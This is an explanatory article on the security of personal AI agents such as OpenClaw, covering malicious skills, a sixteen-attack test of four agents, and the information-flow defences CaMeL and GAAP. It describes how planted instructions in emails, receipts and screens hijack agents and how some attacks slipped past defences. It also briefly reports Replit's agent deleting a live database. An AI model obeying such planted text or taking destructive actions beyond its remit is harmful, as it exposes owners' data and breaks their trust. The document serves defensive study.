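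The new version also makes it easier to give OpenClaw keys. According to Help Net Security, the guided set-up begins by searching the computer for AI services the owner can already access, such as Codex or ChatGPT. This saves the owner from copying keys by hand, but accepting the suggestions connects the agent to existing accounts instead of separate ones with lower limits.

### Skills written by strangers

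Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which can include programs as well as instructions. Pirch and colleagues report that online marketplaces offered more than a million skills by the time they wrote, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026.

Skills are difficult to check because the model chooses the tool calls while it works, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model, task or conversation. Attackers can also exploit skills written without malicious intent. In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) assembled 131 skills that could do harm if a planted instruction triggered them. Of these, 22 sent messages or contacted people, 20 exported data and 18 handled money. In tests with these and other scenarios, they found serious weaknesses in how OpenClaw handled requests, tools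 and memory.

OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, now scans what people upload. OpenClaw's blog lists scanners from VirusTotal, Nvidia and the Chinese company Tencent, and a card for each skill showing what it does and where it came from. Automatic scanning also produces false alarms. In one month in spring 2026, ClawHub's team closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly marked as suspicious.

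No one has published a figure for how many malicious skills the scanners miss, but a small experiment on a related problem gives some idea of how hard they are to detect. For *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) made a malicious version of each of eight harmless tools, keeping the description and visible function the same. Their system ran all 16 tools, observed the effects and classified 88% of them correctly. When it also analysed the source code, it found more dangerous behaviour but blocked more harmless tools. Sixteen tools are too few to estimate an error rate for a marketplace, but the results suggest that a description alone is poor evidence of what a tool does.

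*Plugins* carry more risk than skills because they run inside the gateway, with all its access. OpenClaw scans plugins before installing them and blocks any with critical findings, but the project tells owners to treat every plugin as trusted code.

### How many vulnerabilities

Published counts of OpenClaw's flaws range from 24 to more than 1,300, because the people counting meant different things.

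| Who counted | When | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerry Gamblin, whose list Pirch and colleagues cite | 27 April 2026 | Entries in the public CVE catalogue since November 2025 | More than 100, including 5 critical and 41 high |
| OpenClaw | 30 April 2026 | Reports on GitHub since 10 January | 1,309, of which the project published 535 and rejected 746 as invalid |
| Trail of Bits, a security firm | September 2026 | Flaws confirmed in one audit | 24, of which 2 were high, 16 medium and 6 low |

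A security report on GitHub is unconfirmed until a maintainer has checked it. According to OpenClaw's account of its own security work, the reports that senders rated critical were the least reliable. The project published 14 of these 109 reports and rejected 95. Some described only the agent's ability to run commands, which it was built to do. Not every published report receives a CVE number, which helps explain why Gamblin's count is lower than 535.

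But the project decides which reports are valid by its own definition of a flaw. It normally rejects a report if a planted instruction misled the model without getting past a login, a policy or a sandbox, even though an owner could lose files this way. The 746 rejected reports may therefore include real dangers that OpenClaw doesn't count as flaws.

These numbers can't be used to compare OpenClaw with less popular agents, because more people look for flaws in a famous project. That attention came late, though, since in February Fort, whose company sells security audits, wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that millions of people were running OpenClaw while very few were auditing it.

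### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues, who work in Berlin and at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, tested whether the protections in this kind of agent work. They chose the most popular open-source project from each of four groups in May 2026:

- OpenClaw, which aims for the widest range of features.
- IronClaw, a rewrite that puts security first and runs many of its tools in small sandboxes.
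- Nanobot, whose core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code.
- NemoClaw, from Nvidia, which runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container with filtered network access.

Each agent ran in its own virtual machine with the recommended default settings where possible, except that the researchers turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default, as its documentation advises. The agents used Qwen3.5-122b, a model anyone can download. Before each attack, the researchers restored the virtual machine to a clean state. During the attack, a monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded which files the agent changed and which addresses it contacted, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

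In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker was a person allowed to message the agent. In the other five, the attacker supplied a skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

| Group, with number of attacks | What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface (2) | Get a command in a file executed; download and run a new program | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
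| Isolation (5) | Read or change another user's data; read another skill's files; overwrite memory; list other users' accounts | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing (5) | Change the agent's code or settings; read its standing instructions, environment variables or stored credentials | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering (2) | Message a third person; fetch any web address | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logging (2) | Tamper with logs; evade the security audit | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
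| Total (16) | | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

The totals for IronClaw and Nanobot are lower partly because some attacks didn't apply. Four attacks needed features that IronClaw lacked, and one needed a feature that Nanobot lacked. Missing features make an agent safer, but they don't show that its defences work. Of the attacks that applied, 7 out of 12 succeeded against IronClaw and 7 out of 15 against Nanobot.

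Two attacks worked on all four agents, and the researchers found no protection against either. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a second user got it by asking. In the other, an attacker had the agent send an unrequested message to a third person.

### What the sandboxes blocked

The agents differed most on the sandboxing tests. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed all five. The other three agents passed 13 of their 15. The two failures came from small mistakes that let an attacker change IronClaw's configuration and read NemoClaw's standing instructions. Nanobot passed all five, but someone who installs it without turning on the sandbox shouldn't expect the same result.

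A sandbox doesn't stop the two attacks that worked everywhere. The first user's secret is in the agent's own records, which the agent has to read to work, and sending messages is one of its normal functions. NemoClaw protected the host computer quite well but still failed all five isolation tests, because everything those attacks needed was inside the container with the agent.

Partial filters worked badly too. IronClaw limits which web addresses its sandboxed tools can contact, but an attacker could still get it to fetch any page. NemoClaw, which filters traffic at the edge of the whole container, was the only agent to prevent this. It is debatable whether this should count as an attack, since people expect a personal assistant to browse the web. It matters mainly when the agent also has something worth stealing.

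Most of the attacks were direct requests for the agent to do something harmful, with little effort to disguise them. Pirch and colleagues chose this approach because they assume that an attacker can always find some text that fools the model, and they wanted to test what stops the agent after that. The experiment is therefore a better measure of the software around the model than of the model's own resistance to attack.

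The model still made a large difference on OpenClaw. The researchers repeated the attacks with other models, mostly without adapting the wording. The number that worked against OpenClaw fell from 16 with Qwen to 11 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, nine with Gemini 2.5 Flash and five with GPT-5.5. Against IronClaw, seven attacks still worked with each Gemini model and six with GPT-5.5. IronClaw's results barely changed because its software had already blocked the attacks that depended on a compliant model, while on OpenClaw the model's refusal was often the only obstacle.

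An owner who uses a strong model is therefore safer than the score of 16 suggests, at least against blunt requests. The researchers doubt that this protection would last. On IronClaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret until the researchers added a simple injection. GPT-5.5 read the secret and returned it with parts blacked out. On OpenClaw, even GPT-5.5 disclosed it.

### The model as an untrusted user

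Pirch and colleagues explain these results with the earlier comparison of the harness to a kernel and the model to an untrusted user. A user may open a malicious attachment, but the kernel still stops them from reading another person's files.

| In an agent | In an operating system |
|---|---|
| Model | Untrusted user |
| Harness | Kernel |
| Tools | System calls |
| Skills | Programs |
| The model's input | Memory |
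| Saved files | Disk storage |
| Gateway | Network connection |
| Scheduled jobs and heartbeat | Scheduler |

Comparing these agents to operating systems gives a list of known protections to look for, in place of a vague question about trust. Operating systems run programs with limited permissions; likewise, a skill that reports the weather shouldn't be able to open the mailbox. They protect their logs from the programs they record, whereas most of these agents write logs to an ordinary file that a malicious skill can overwrite. They also offer programs a fixed set of system calls, but in OpenClaw a skill can replace a trusted tool with its own version, and the agent will call it without detecting the change.

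Some of these protections already exist in individual agents, and Pirch and colleagues think combining them would improve security without new research. Sandboxes and network filters are the obvious ones to combine.

The comparison works less well for memory. An operating system gives each program its own memory, which other programs can't read. An agent puts the results of successive tool calls into the same input, so the text of a receipt can influence what the agent does with the calendar. The researchers suggest running each skill with a fresh input that contains only the data it needs, but none of the four agents did this.

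The comparison with a computer fails more seriously when it comes to separating instructions from data. A computer also stores both in the same memory, and attackers once exploited this by inserting code where a program expected data. Processors can now mark an area of memory as data and refuse to execute anything in it. A language model has no equivalent protection, so the harness can only limit what happens after the model has read an instruction hidden in white text.

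The comparison also tends to hide a difference in permissions. A well-run operating system gives an untrusted user very few rights, whereas OpenClaw's default settings give the model, its untrusted user, all the rights of the owner's account.

### One trusted operator

OpenClaw's maintainers agree that the model can't be trusted. The September 2026 version of their *Security trust model* describes most failures as cases where "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." It advises owners to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to assume that someone will manipulate the model anyway.

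The maintainers disagree with the researchers about who needs protection from whom. Each OpenClaw gateway supports one owner or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message an agent shares its access to tools. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate computers or at least under separate accounts. By this standard, it isn't a flaw if a user asks for another user's secret and gets it, and neither are most of the 11 attacks that began with a permitted sender.

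This is a reasonable design for one person with one agent. But an attacker can use an instruction planted in an email to request the same things as a permitted sender, so several of those attacks matter even to an owner who doesn't share the agent. Many owners do share. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* warns that in a shared installation, one user's conversations, files and API keys become visible to another. OpenClaw now encourages sharing. Version 2.0 lets several people work with one agent in the same session, and a later feature called Multiplayer is meant for teams. As more people share an agent, it becomes more likely that some of them don't trust each other and that someone forwards a hostile email.

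OpenClaw has also changed one default to allow more sharing. In May 2026, its tools for reading past conversations covered only the current session and any helpers it had started. By September, an agent running outside a sandbox could by default list, read and search every conversation on the gateway, including those of other users. The maintainers say this fits the rule of one trusted group per gateway, and an owner can restrict it. But the change makes it easier for information to leak between users, a problem researchers had found in all four agents months earlier.

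The argument over defaults began earlier, with the paper *Agents of Chaos*. According to OpenClaw, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. OpenClaw objected that the researchers had given the agents administrator rights, broad shell access and no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. The objection about administrator rights is fair. The rest is weaker because, according to OpenClaw's documentation from the same spring, an ordinary installation also has no sandbox and runs shell commands without user approval.

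### Fixes and current defaults

OpenClaw has fixed many bugs that count as security flaws even by its own definition, including faulty logins, sandbox escapes and mistakes in handling approvals. It moved features out of the core into plugins, so an installation contains less code that could go wrong. It also lets owners store a reference to a key instead of the key itself, which keeps the key out of prompts and logs.

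Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw for subtler problems. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) summarises the recurring ones. Permissions sometimes got lost when one request led to several steps. Sometimes the software checked one resource and then acted on another, much as Docker's credential proxy did. A long-running task could keep using access that the owner had withdrawn. ClawBeat reports that the auditors found nothing critical and that OpenClaw has fixed everything that needed action.

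Some fixes cover only one of the ways an agent can make a change. The agent has a tool for editing OpenClaw's configuration, and since spring that tool has blocked most changes, including any to the rules on approving commands. But the configuration is an ordinary file in the owner's home directory. Without a sandbox, the agent's shell runs under the owner's account and can edit the file directly.

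The defaults now protect the entrance to the agent much better than what lies behind it.

| Setting | Default | As documented in |
|---|---|---|
| Direct messages from strangers | OpenClaw ignores them until the owner approves a pairing code | May 2026 |
| Connections to the gateway | Only from the same computer, with a login | May 2026 |
| Browser | Uses its own profile and can't open addresses on the private network | May 2026 |
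| Sandbox | Off | May 2026; still off in version 2.0 |
| Shell commands on the owner's computer | Run without approval | September 2026 |
| Other conversations on the gateway | Any agent with tools can read them if it runs outside a sandbox | September 2026 |

The maintainers say they deliberately left out approval prompts for the owner's convenience. People quickly tire of such prompts, so adding one to every command might achieve little. OpenClaw has since introduced an optional automatic mode, in which fixed rules apply first, a reviewer handles low-risk commands that the rules don't cover, and a person decides the rest. The lack of a sandbox is harder to defend, since a sandbox would protect owners without asking them anything. But it would also prevent some of the tasks people install the agent for, such as organising the files on their own computer.

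### A separate machine with its own accounts

If the agent has all the rights of the account it runs under, the owner can make it safer by running it under an account with access to very little. For agents shared by a company's staff, OpenClaw recommends a dedicated computer, virtual machine or container, with its own user account, browser profile and online accounts. It advises against signing in there with a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager. The same advice makes sense for someone running an agent at home. OpenClaw also suggests giving the agent its own phone number for apps like WhatsApp, so that it can't read the owner's private chats.

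For the receipts, the owner could set up a small computer that runs only OpenClaw, give the agent its own email address and forward each receipt there. If the white line then takes over the agent, the agent can reach the forwarded receipts, its own mailbox, its chat account and a model API key, which should have a spending limit. It can't reach the owner's mailbox, cloud keys or family photos, because these were never on the machine.

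This setup requires an extra computer and more work than installing OpenClaw on a laptop. The owner has to forward mail, keep a second system up to date and do without an assistant that can see everything. A virtual machine on an existing computer is cheaper and offers much of the same protection, as long as it shares only the folders the agent needs.

The separation is also easy to undo. If the owner pairs the everyday laptop as a node, the agent can run commands on it again. Connecting the main mailbox to avoid forwarding messages restores the agent's access to years of correspondence, and signing in to a personal account once in the agent's browser may leave the agent logged in for good. The agent's computer may also be able to reach other devices on the home network, unless the owner puts it on a guest network or blocks those connections.

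Running the agent on a separate machine doesn't protect the data the agent holds. To reduce that risk, OpenClaw suggests having a second agent, with read-only tools or none, read untrusted text and pass a summary to the main agent. The summary could still repeat an instruction planted in the text, but the agent that reads the original can't act on it.

Separate accounts also make it much easier to recover. After an incident, OpenClaw advises the owner to stop the gateway, close any outside access to it, replace every key that may have leaked and read the transcripts. On a personal laptop, the owner might have to change the password of every account in the browser. On the receipts machine, the owner replaces the agent's few keys and passwords, erases the disk and reinstalls OpenClaw.

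## CaMeL and GAAP: rules on where data may go

A separate machine keeps OpenClaw away from data it doesn't need, but it still has to handle the data it does need. Suppose the user asks it to add up October's receipts and email the total to an accountant. The agent has to read private mail, read text written by strangers and send a message, so it meets all three conditions of Willison's test.

A sandbox around the whole agent must allow connections to the mail service. From outside, an email with the total to the accountant looks much like an email with all forty receipts to a thief, because both go to the same server with the same valid key.

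To distinguish them, a program has to track where the message's contents came from and who will receive them. Computer scientists have studied this kind of tracking, called *information flow control*, since the 1970s. Two research systems apply it to agents. CaMeL mainly prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, while GAAP prevents private data from reaching anyone the user hasn't approved.

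### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, traces the idea to a two-model design he proposed in 2023. A *privileged* model receives the user's request and can call tools, but is never given untrusted text. A *quarantined* model reads the untrusted text but has no tools.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design in 2025. If the accountant's address is in an email, the quarantined model has to extract it, and a planted instruction can make that model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the right document to the wrong person, even though it never read the instruction. CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", closes the gap by also tracking where each value came from.

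For the receipts, the privileged model would write a short program in a restricted form of Python, roughly like this:

```
receipts = search_mail("October receipts")
total = 0
for receipt in receipts:
    total = total + ask_reader("What is the amount?", receipt, type=number)
send_email(to=contacts["accountant"], body=total)
```

CaMeL then proceeds as follows:

1. An interpreter, the program that executes the code, runs the mail search and stores the receipts. The privileged model never sees them.
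2. The interpreter passes each receipt to the quarantined model, which returns an amount. The white line in the seventeenth receipt reaches this model, but the model can't call a tool and the program accepts only a number.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. The total inherits tags from the receipts, because the program calculated it from them.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a *policy*. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, this is a Python function that examines the tool call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

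The address here comes from the user's contacts, so a sensible policy would allow the message. If the program had taken the address from an email instead, the tag would show this, and the policy could block the message or require the user's approval.

The white line can therefore change an amount but can't add a step to the program. Security researchers call this property *control-flow integrity*. If the program contains branches, such as "if the total is over $1,000, also notify my partner", untrusted text can still influence which branch runs.

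The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting an amount is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could read the receipts. The company that runs the privileged model would then see the request but not the receipts.

### Later tests of CaMeL

According to the 2025 CaMeL paper, the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel. Models have changed a good deal since then, and later tests of how much work CaMeL can do have been less favourable.

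In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when CaMeL was placed around each agent.

The remaining attacks all exploited handoffs between agents. In a separate demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included the result in its request to a third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The synced memory file in the three-machine example caused the same kind of failure, because the record of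 where text came from was lost when it passed between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, and an interpreter that stops tool results from entering the instruction channel. With this design, no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

CaMeL reduced the number of tasks completed by much more than these attack rates might suggest. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for cooperating agents, it lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The separate channels lowered those two models' success rates by less than one further point.

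GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark even without CaMeL, so on these figures adding CaMeL would reduce the number of tasks it completes without measurably improving security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks, adapted to the model, might still succeed, and the case for using CaMeL with a strong model depends on that possibility. Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's developers, also worked on this evaluation, so it isn't fully independent.

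The researchers also ran CaMeL without any policies, so the test covered the separation of the models but not the check on the accountant's address. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning policies on halved CaMeL's success rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

CaMeL does worst when the agent can't plan the whole task in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) counted only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. They wrote 60 new ones in which the agent has to change its plan as it goes and follow helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison, though three of those models completed more than half without a defence.

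No attack succeeded against CaMeL in that test either, but that is easy for a system that completes no tasks. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and a better planner might anticipate more situations. But it still couldn't follow a necessary instruction that it isn't allowed to read.

### How GAAP follows private data

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and assumes that the privileged model will behave properly if it never reads hostile text. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the request itself contained the attack, so CaMeL would have based its plan on a malicious request.

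GAAP (Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy) relies on neither assumption. Stanley, Verma and colleagues designed it to protect private data even if an adversary controls everything the model outputs. They described it in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, first published in April 2026, and have since tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The model again writes a plan, but in a small language with only two kinds of instruction: tool calls and if-statements. GAAP labels each piece of private data when the plan obtains it and copies the labels to anything the plan derives from it. If *L*(*x*) is the set of labels on *x*, then

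*L*(total) = *L*(receipt 1) ∪ *L*(receipt 2) ∪ … ∪ *L*(receipt 40).

Before each tool call, GAAP works out who might see the data in it. The call goes ahead only if the user has allowed every label on that data to reach each of those parties. If GAAP has no record for a given label and party, it prompts the user and saves the answer, unless the user chooses to allow it only once.

The first time the agent emails the total, the user would have to approve sending data from the October receipts to the accountant. If the white line gets the model to try to send the receipts to a stranger, GAAP has no permission to send that data to that person, so it stops and asks the user. It doesn't have to detect the attack, because it makes the same check when the model picks the wrong address by mistake.

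GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party. For example, a user who needs help with a form stores their date of birth in GAAP's database, and the plan refers to it by name. The interpreter can enter the date in the form without showing it to the model.

If the plan has to change midway, GAAP can return selected results to the model, with the user's permission, and let it write a new plan. Every tool call in the new plan then carries the labels of whatever the model has seen. This lets GAAP handle many tasks that CaMeL can't, but labels build up as the task continues.

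GAAP also records past disclosures. If the agent gives an airline the user's passport number, GAAP treats a later booking confirmation from the airline as possibly containing that number. When the user asks the agent to forward the confirmation to a friend, GAAP can warn that doing so may reveal the passport number.

GAAP uses *annotations*, written by people, that describe what each tool does with data. For example, an annotation can specify that an email reveals its contents to the address in the "to" field. This lets GAAP request permission to share one file with one recipient. Without annotations, the request might cover every file on the computer and everyone the mail service can reach.

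Annotations have to be accurate. Copying them from a tool's own description would be unsafe, since the malicious tools that Ravindran and Deochake built had harmless descriptions. Stanley and colleagues propose a public library of annotations that anyone can audit. If an untrusted service has no annotations, GAAP treats its output as if it may contain anything the service has received.

### What GAAP guarantees

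GAAP's guarantee applies even if an adversary sees everything the model receives, controls everything it outputs and runs some or all of the outside services. The adversary can learn only the private data that the user has authorised the model's provider or those services to receive. GAAP enforces this with ordinary software, so it doesn't depend on a model detecting an attack.

It doesn't cover private data that the user types into the request, or metadata such as when the user made each request. It also doesn't protect the *integrity* of data or systems, so a hijacked agent can still delete or change things as long as this doesn't disclose private data without permission.

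The following table applies both designs to the receipts, with the accountant's address in an email.

| What the white line tries to do | CaMeL | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Send the receipts to a stranger | The program contains no such step | Stops the message unless the user approves the stranger |
| Replace the accountant's address | A policy can catch it; without one, the email goes to the attacker | Asks about the new address |
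| Delete the mailbox | The program contains no such step | Doesn't prevent it |
| Change an amount | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it |

Stanley and colleagues point out that the two designs could work together. One would limit what untrusted text can make the agent do, and the other would limit where private data can go.

### GAAP's results and costs

Stanley and colleagues tested privacy on 20 tasks with 48 tools, trying seven kinds of planted instruction on each task. They compared GAAP with an unprotected agent and two defences that use a second model: one where the second model judges each tool call, and Conseca, where it writes rules for the task from trusted information.

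| Measure | Unprotected agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack that worked on at least one task | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Cost of running AgentDojo and AgentDyn once | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

Five of the seven attacks worked at least once against each of the other two defences. GAAP's developers chose the tasks and attacks themselves, but they base their argument more on the design than on the score. The test mainly shows that the software follows its design on these tasks.

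GAAP completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It did about as well on AgentDojo and about 10% worse on AgentDyn. In the last two tests, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure, so the results measure how well agents work with GAAP's plans, not how often a careful user's refusal would block a task.

They left CaMeL out of the privacy test because it would have needed fixed permissions and private data in the request. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed fewer tasks than GAAP. They ran CaMeL on the older GPT-5 because its success rate fell sharply with GPT-5.6 Sol. Peters-Gill and colleagues had found that stronger models generally lost less performance with CaMeL, so GPT-5.6 Sol is evidently an exception.

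Planning ahead also takes more output tokens, because the model has to write branches that may never run. On AgentDojo, the unprotected agent produced about 40,000 output tokens, GAAP about 530,000, and CaMeL about a million, though CaMeL ran on a different model.

The number of questions matters because too many cause approval fatigue. Over 100 tasks, GAAP averaged 1.5 questions per task when it saved the user's answers and 3.8 when it didn't. For one task, saving answers cut the number of questions from 57 to seven. But 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so saved answers were more useful than they would be for someone whose work varies more.

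### A limit on combinations

Meta's Agents Rule of Two requires supervision only when a session combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or systems, and the ability to change or send things. It doesn't require tracking how data flows.

Meta suggests three ways for an email assistant to comply. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to real private data, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change which restriction it follows during a session. For example, it can research something on the web and then open internal systems if it first permanently loses the ability to communicate.

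The receipts task involves all three properties, so a person would check the email to the accountant. For one email a month, this takes less effort than setting up CaMeL or GAAP, and the person may also notice a wrong total. Manual checking works less well for an agent that sends a hundred messages a day.

Some sessions that the rule permits can still do harm. Replit's agent could access and change a live database, and it deleted the data even though no hostile text was involved. An agent that reads untrusted receipts alongside private records but can't send anything may still give its user a false total. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers.

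Saved memory creates another gap, because a poisoned note brings untrusted input into a later session. Anyone who applies the rule to each session separately must count memory as an input.

### Who writes the rules

CaMeL's developers acknowledged that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. This worries Willison because he struggles with such rules himself after two decades in application security. The policies are Python functions, and an office worker who can't tell whether a shell command is safe is unlikely to write one that checks an email.

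GAAP builds up its rules from the user's decisions. Most people can judge whether their accountant should see their receipts, but a tired user can still approve the wrong recipient. GAAP will then allow the same disclosure without further approval until the user revokes the permission.

CaMeLoT can turn a requirement in ordinary language into a formal rule. It checks the whole plan against its rules before any tool runs, whereas CaMeL checks one call at a time. If a plan disconnects a computer from the network without the required approval, CaMeLoT rejects it and shows the model which sequence of steps broke the rule, so the model can correct the plan. The check may reject some safe plans because it simplifies how loops behave. Nikolaou and colleagues reduce the work of writing rules, but someone still has to decide what the rules should be.

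### Shell commands and screens

Both systems need tools with well-defined effects. A policy can refer to the recipient and body of an email, for example. A shell command may start a script that reads a dozen files, combines them and contacts a website, but the interpreter receives only one line of text. Stanley and colleagues designed GAAP for personal assistants with well-defined tools and note that coding agents are harder to analyse for this reason. A developer could treat everything a shell command returns as private and untrusted, but then the user would have to approve almost every later message.

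Agents that work through the screen have a similar problem, because a click at a certain position can close a window or delete a file. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model plan in advance for whatever might appear on the screen. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. On a benchmark of desktop tasks, these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the best ordinary agents.

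A sandbox with few secrets in it is still the more practical protection for open-ended work with a shell. Tracking data suits repetitive office tasks much better, because they use few tools with clear recipients.

### Leaks through permitted actions

A program can reveal a secret without sending it. If an agent emails someone only when a bank balance is above a threshold, the email reveals that the balance is high, even if it is blank. CaMeL blocks this simple leak, but Garby and colleagues found a less direct one. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich" and changes it only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the variable as depending on the balance. The program can then use the variable to decide whether to send the email.

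They also found that CaMeL retries after a policy blocks a call. Whether the policy blocks the call can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could gradually reveal it. In both cases, the privileged model would first have to write an unusual program, so the danger is greatest when the request itself is hostile.

Garby and colleagues built a language in which every value carries a label through every step, and gave a computer-checked proof that, roughly, secrets can't affect what an outsider sees except through whether the program finishes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in this language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Secure tracking therefore need not reduce task completion as much as CaMeL's policies did, at least on these tasks.

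GAAP labels every step that depends on a private condition. When it blocks a call, the plan continues with an error message that is also labeled, so an attacker can't use the blocked call as a signal. GAAP's guarantee doesn't cover what happens to data after it reaches an approved recipient, so GAAP can't recall the receipts if someone breaks into the accountant's mailbox.

### Actions that are permitted and wrong

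Neither system can determine whether an authorised action is a good idea. In one of GAAP's tests, a plan used the quarantined model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model chose one from an unsafe sender, and the plan used it without further checks.

Attackers can exploit this by steering an agent into a branch already in its plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and ended up on the attacker's website. Comparing the screen with the page's code, or asking a second model, catches some of these tricks, but the researchers got past both checks.

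*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which restricts an agent's web requests and tool calls. The paper leaves open how such a system could check the meaning of free text or the hidden effects of an otherwise valid request. For example, an email to the accountant is a valid request even if the total in it is wrong, so for now a person has to check the total against the receipts.

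### Adoption

It is unclear whether any widely used product tracks data this way. The published accounts from the makers of Claude Cowork, Codex, Docker Sandboxes and OpenClaw describe limits on files, destinations, keys and permissions, but not labels that follow each value from its source to a tool call. GAAP is a prototype with a command-line interface. In February 2026, before GAAP appeared, Li and colleagues judged that existing defences were far from ready for real-world use.

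That criticism applies less to GAAP, which lost far fewer tasks than CaMeL on the benchmark. A company offering it would still have to persuade customers to wait more than six times as long and pay almost three times as much. Customers may accept that for an assistant that sends medical or financial records every night, but few would for an ordinary chat.
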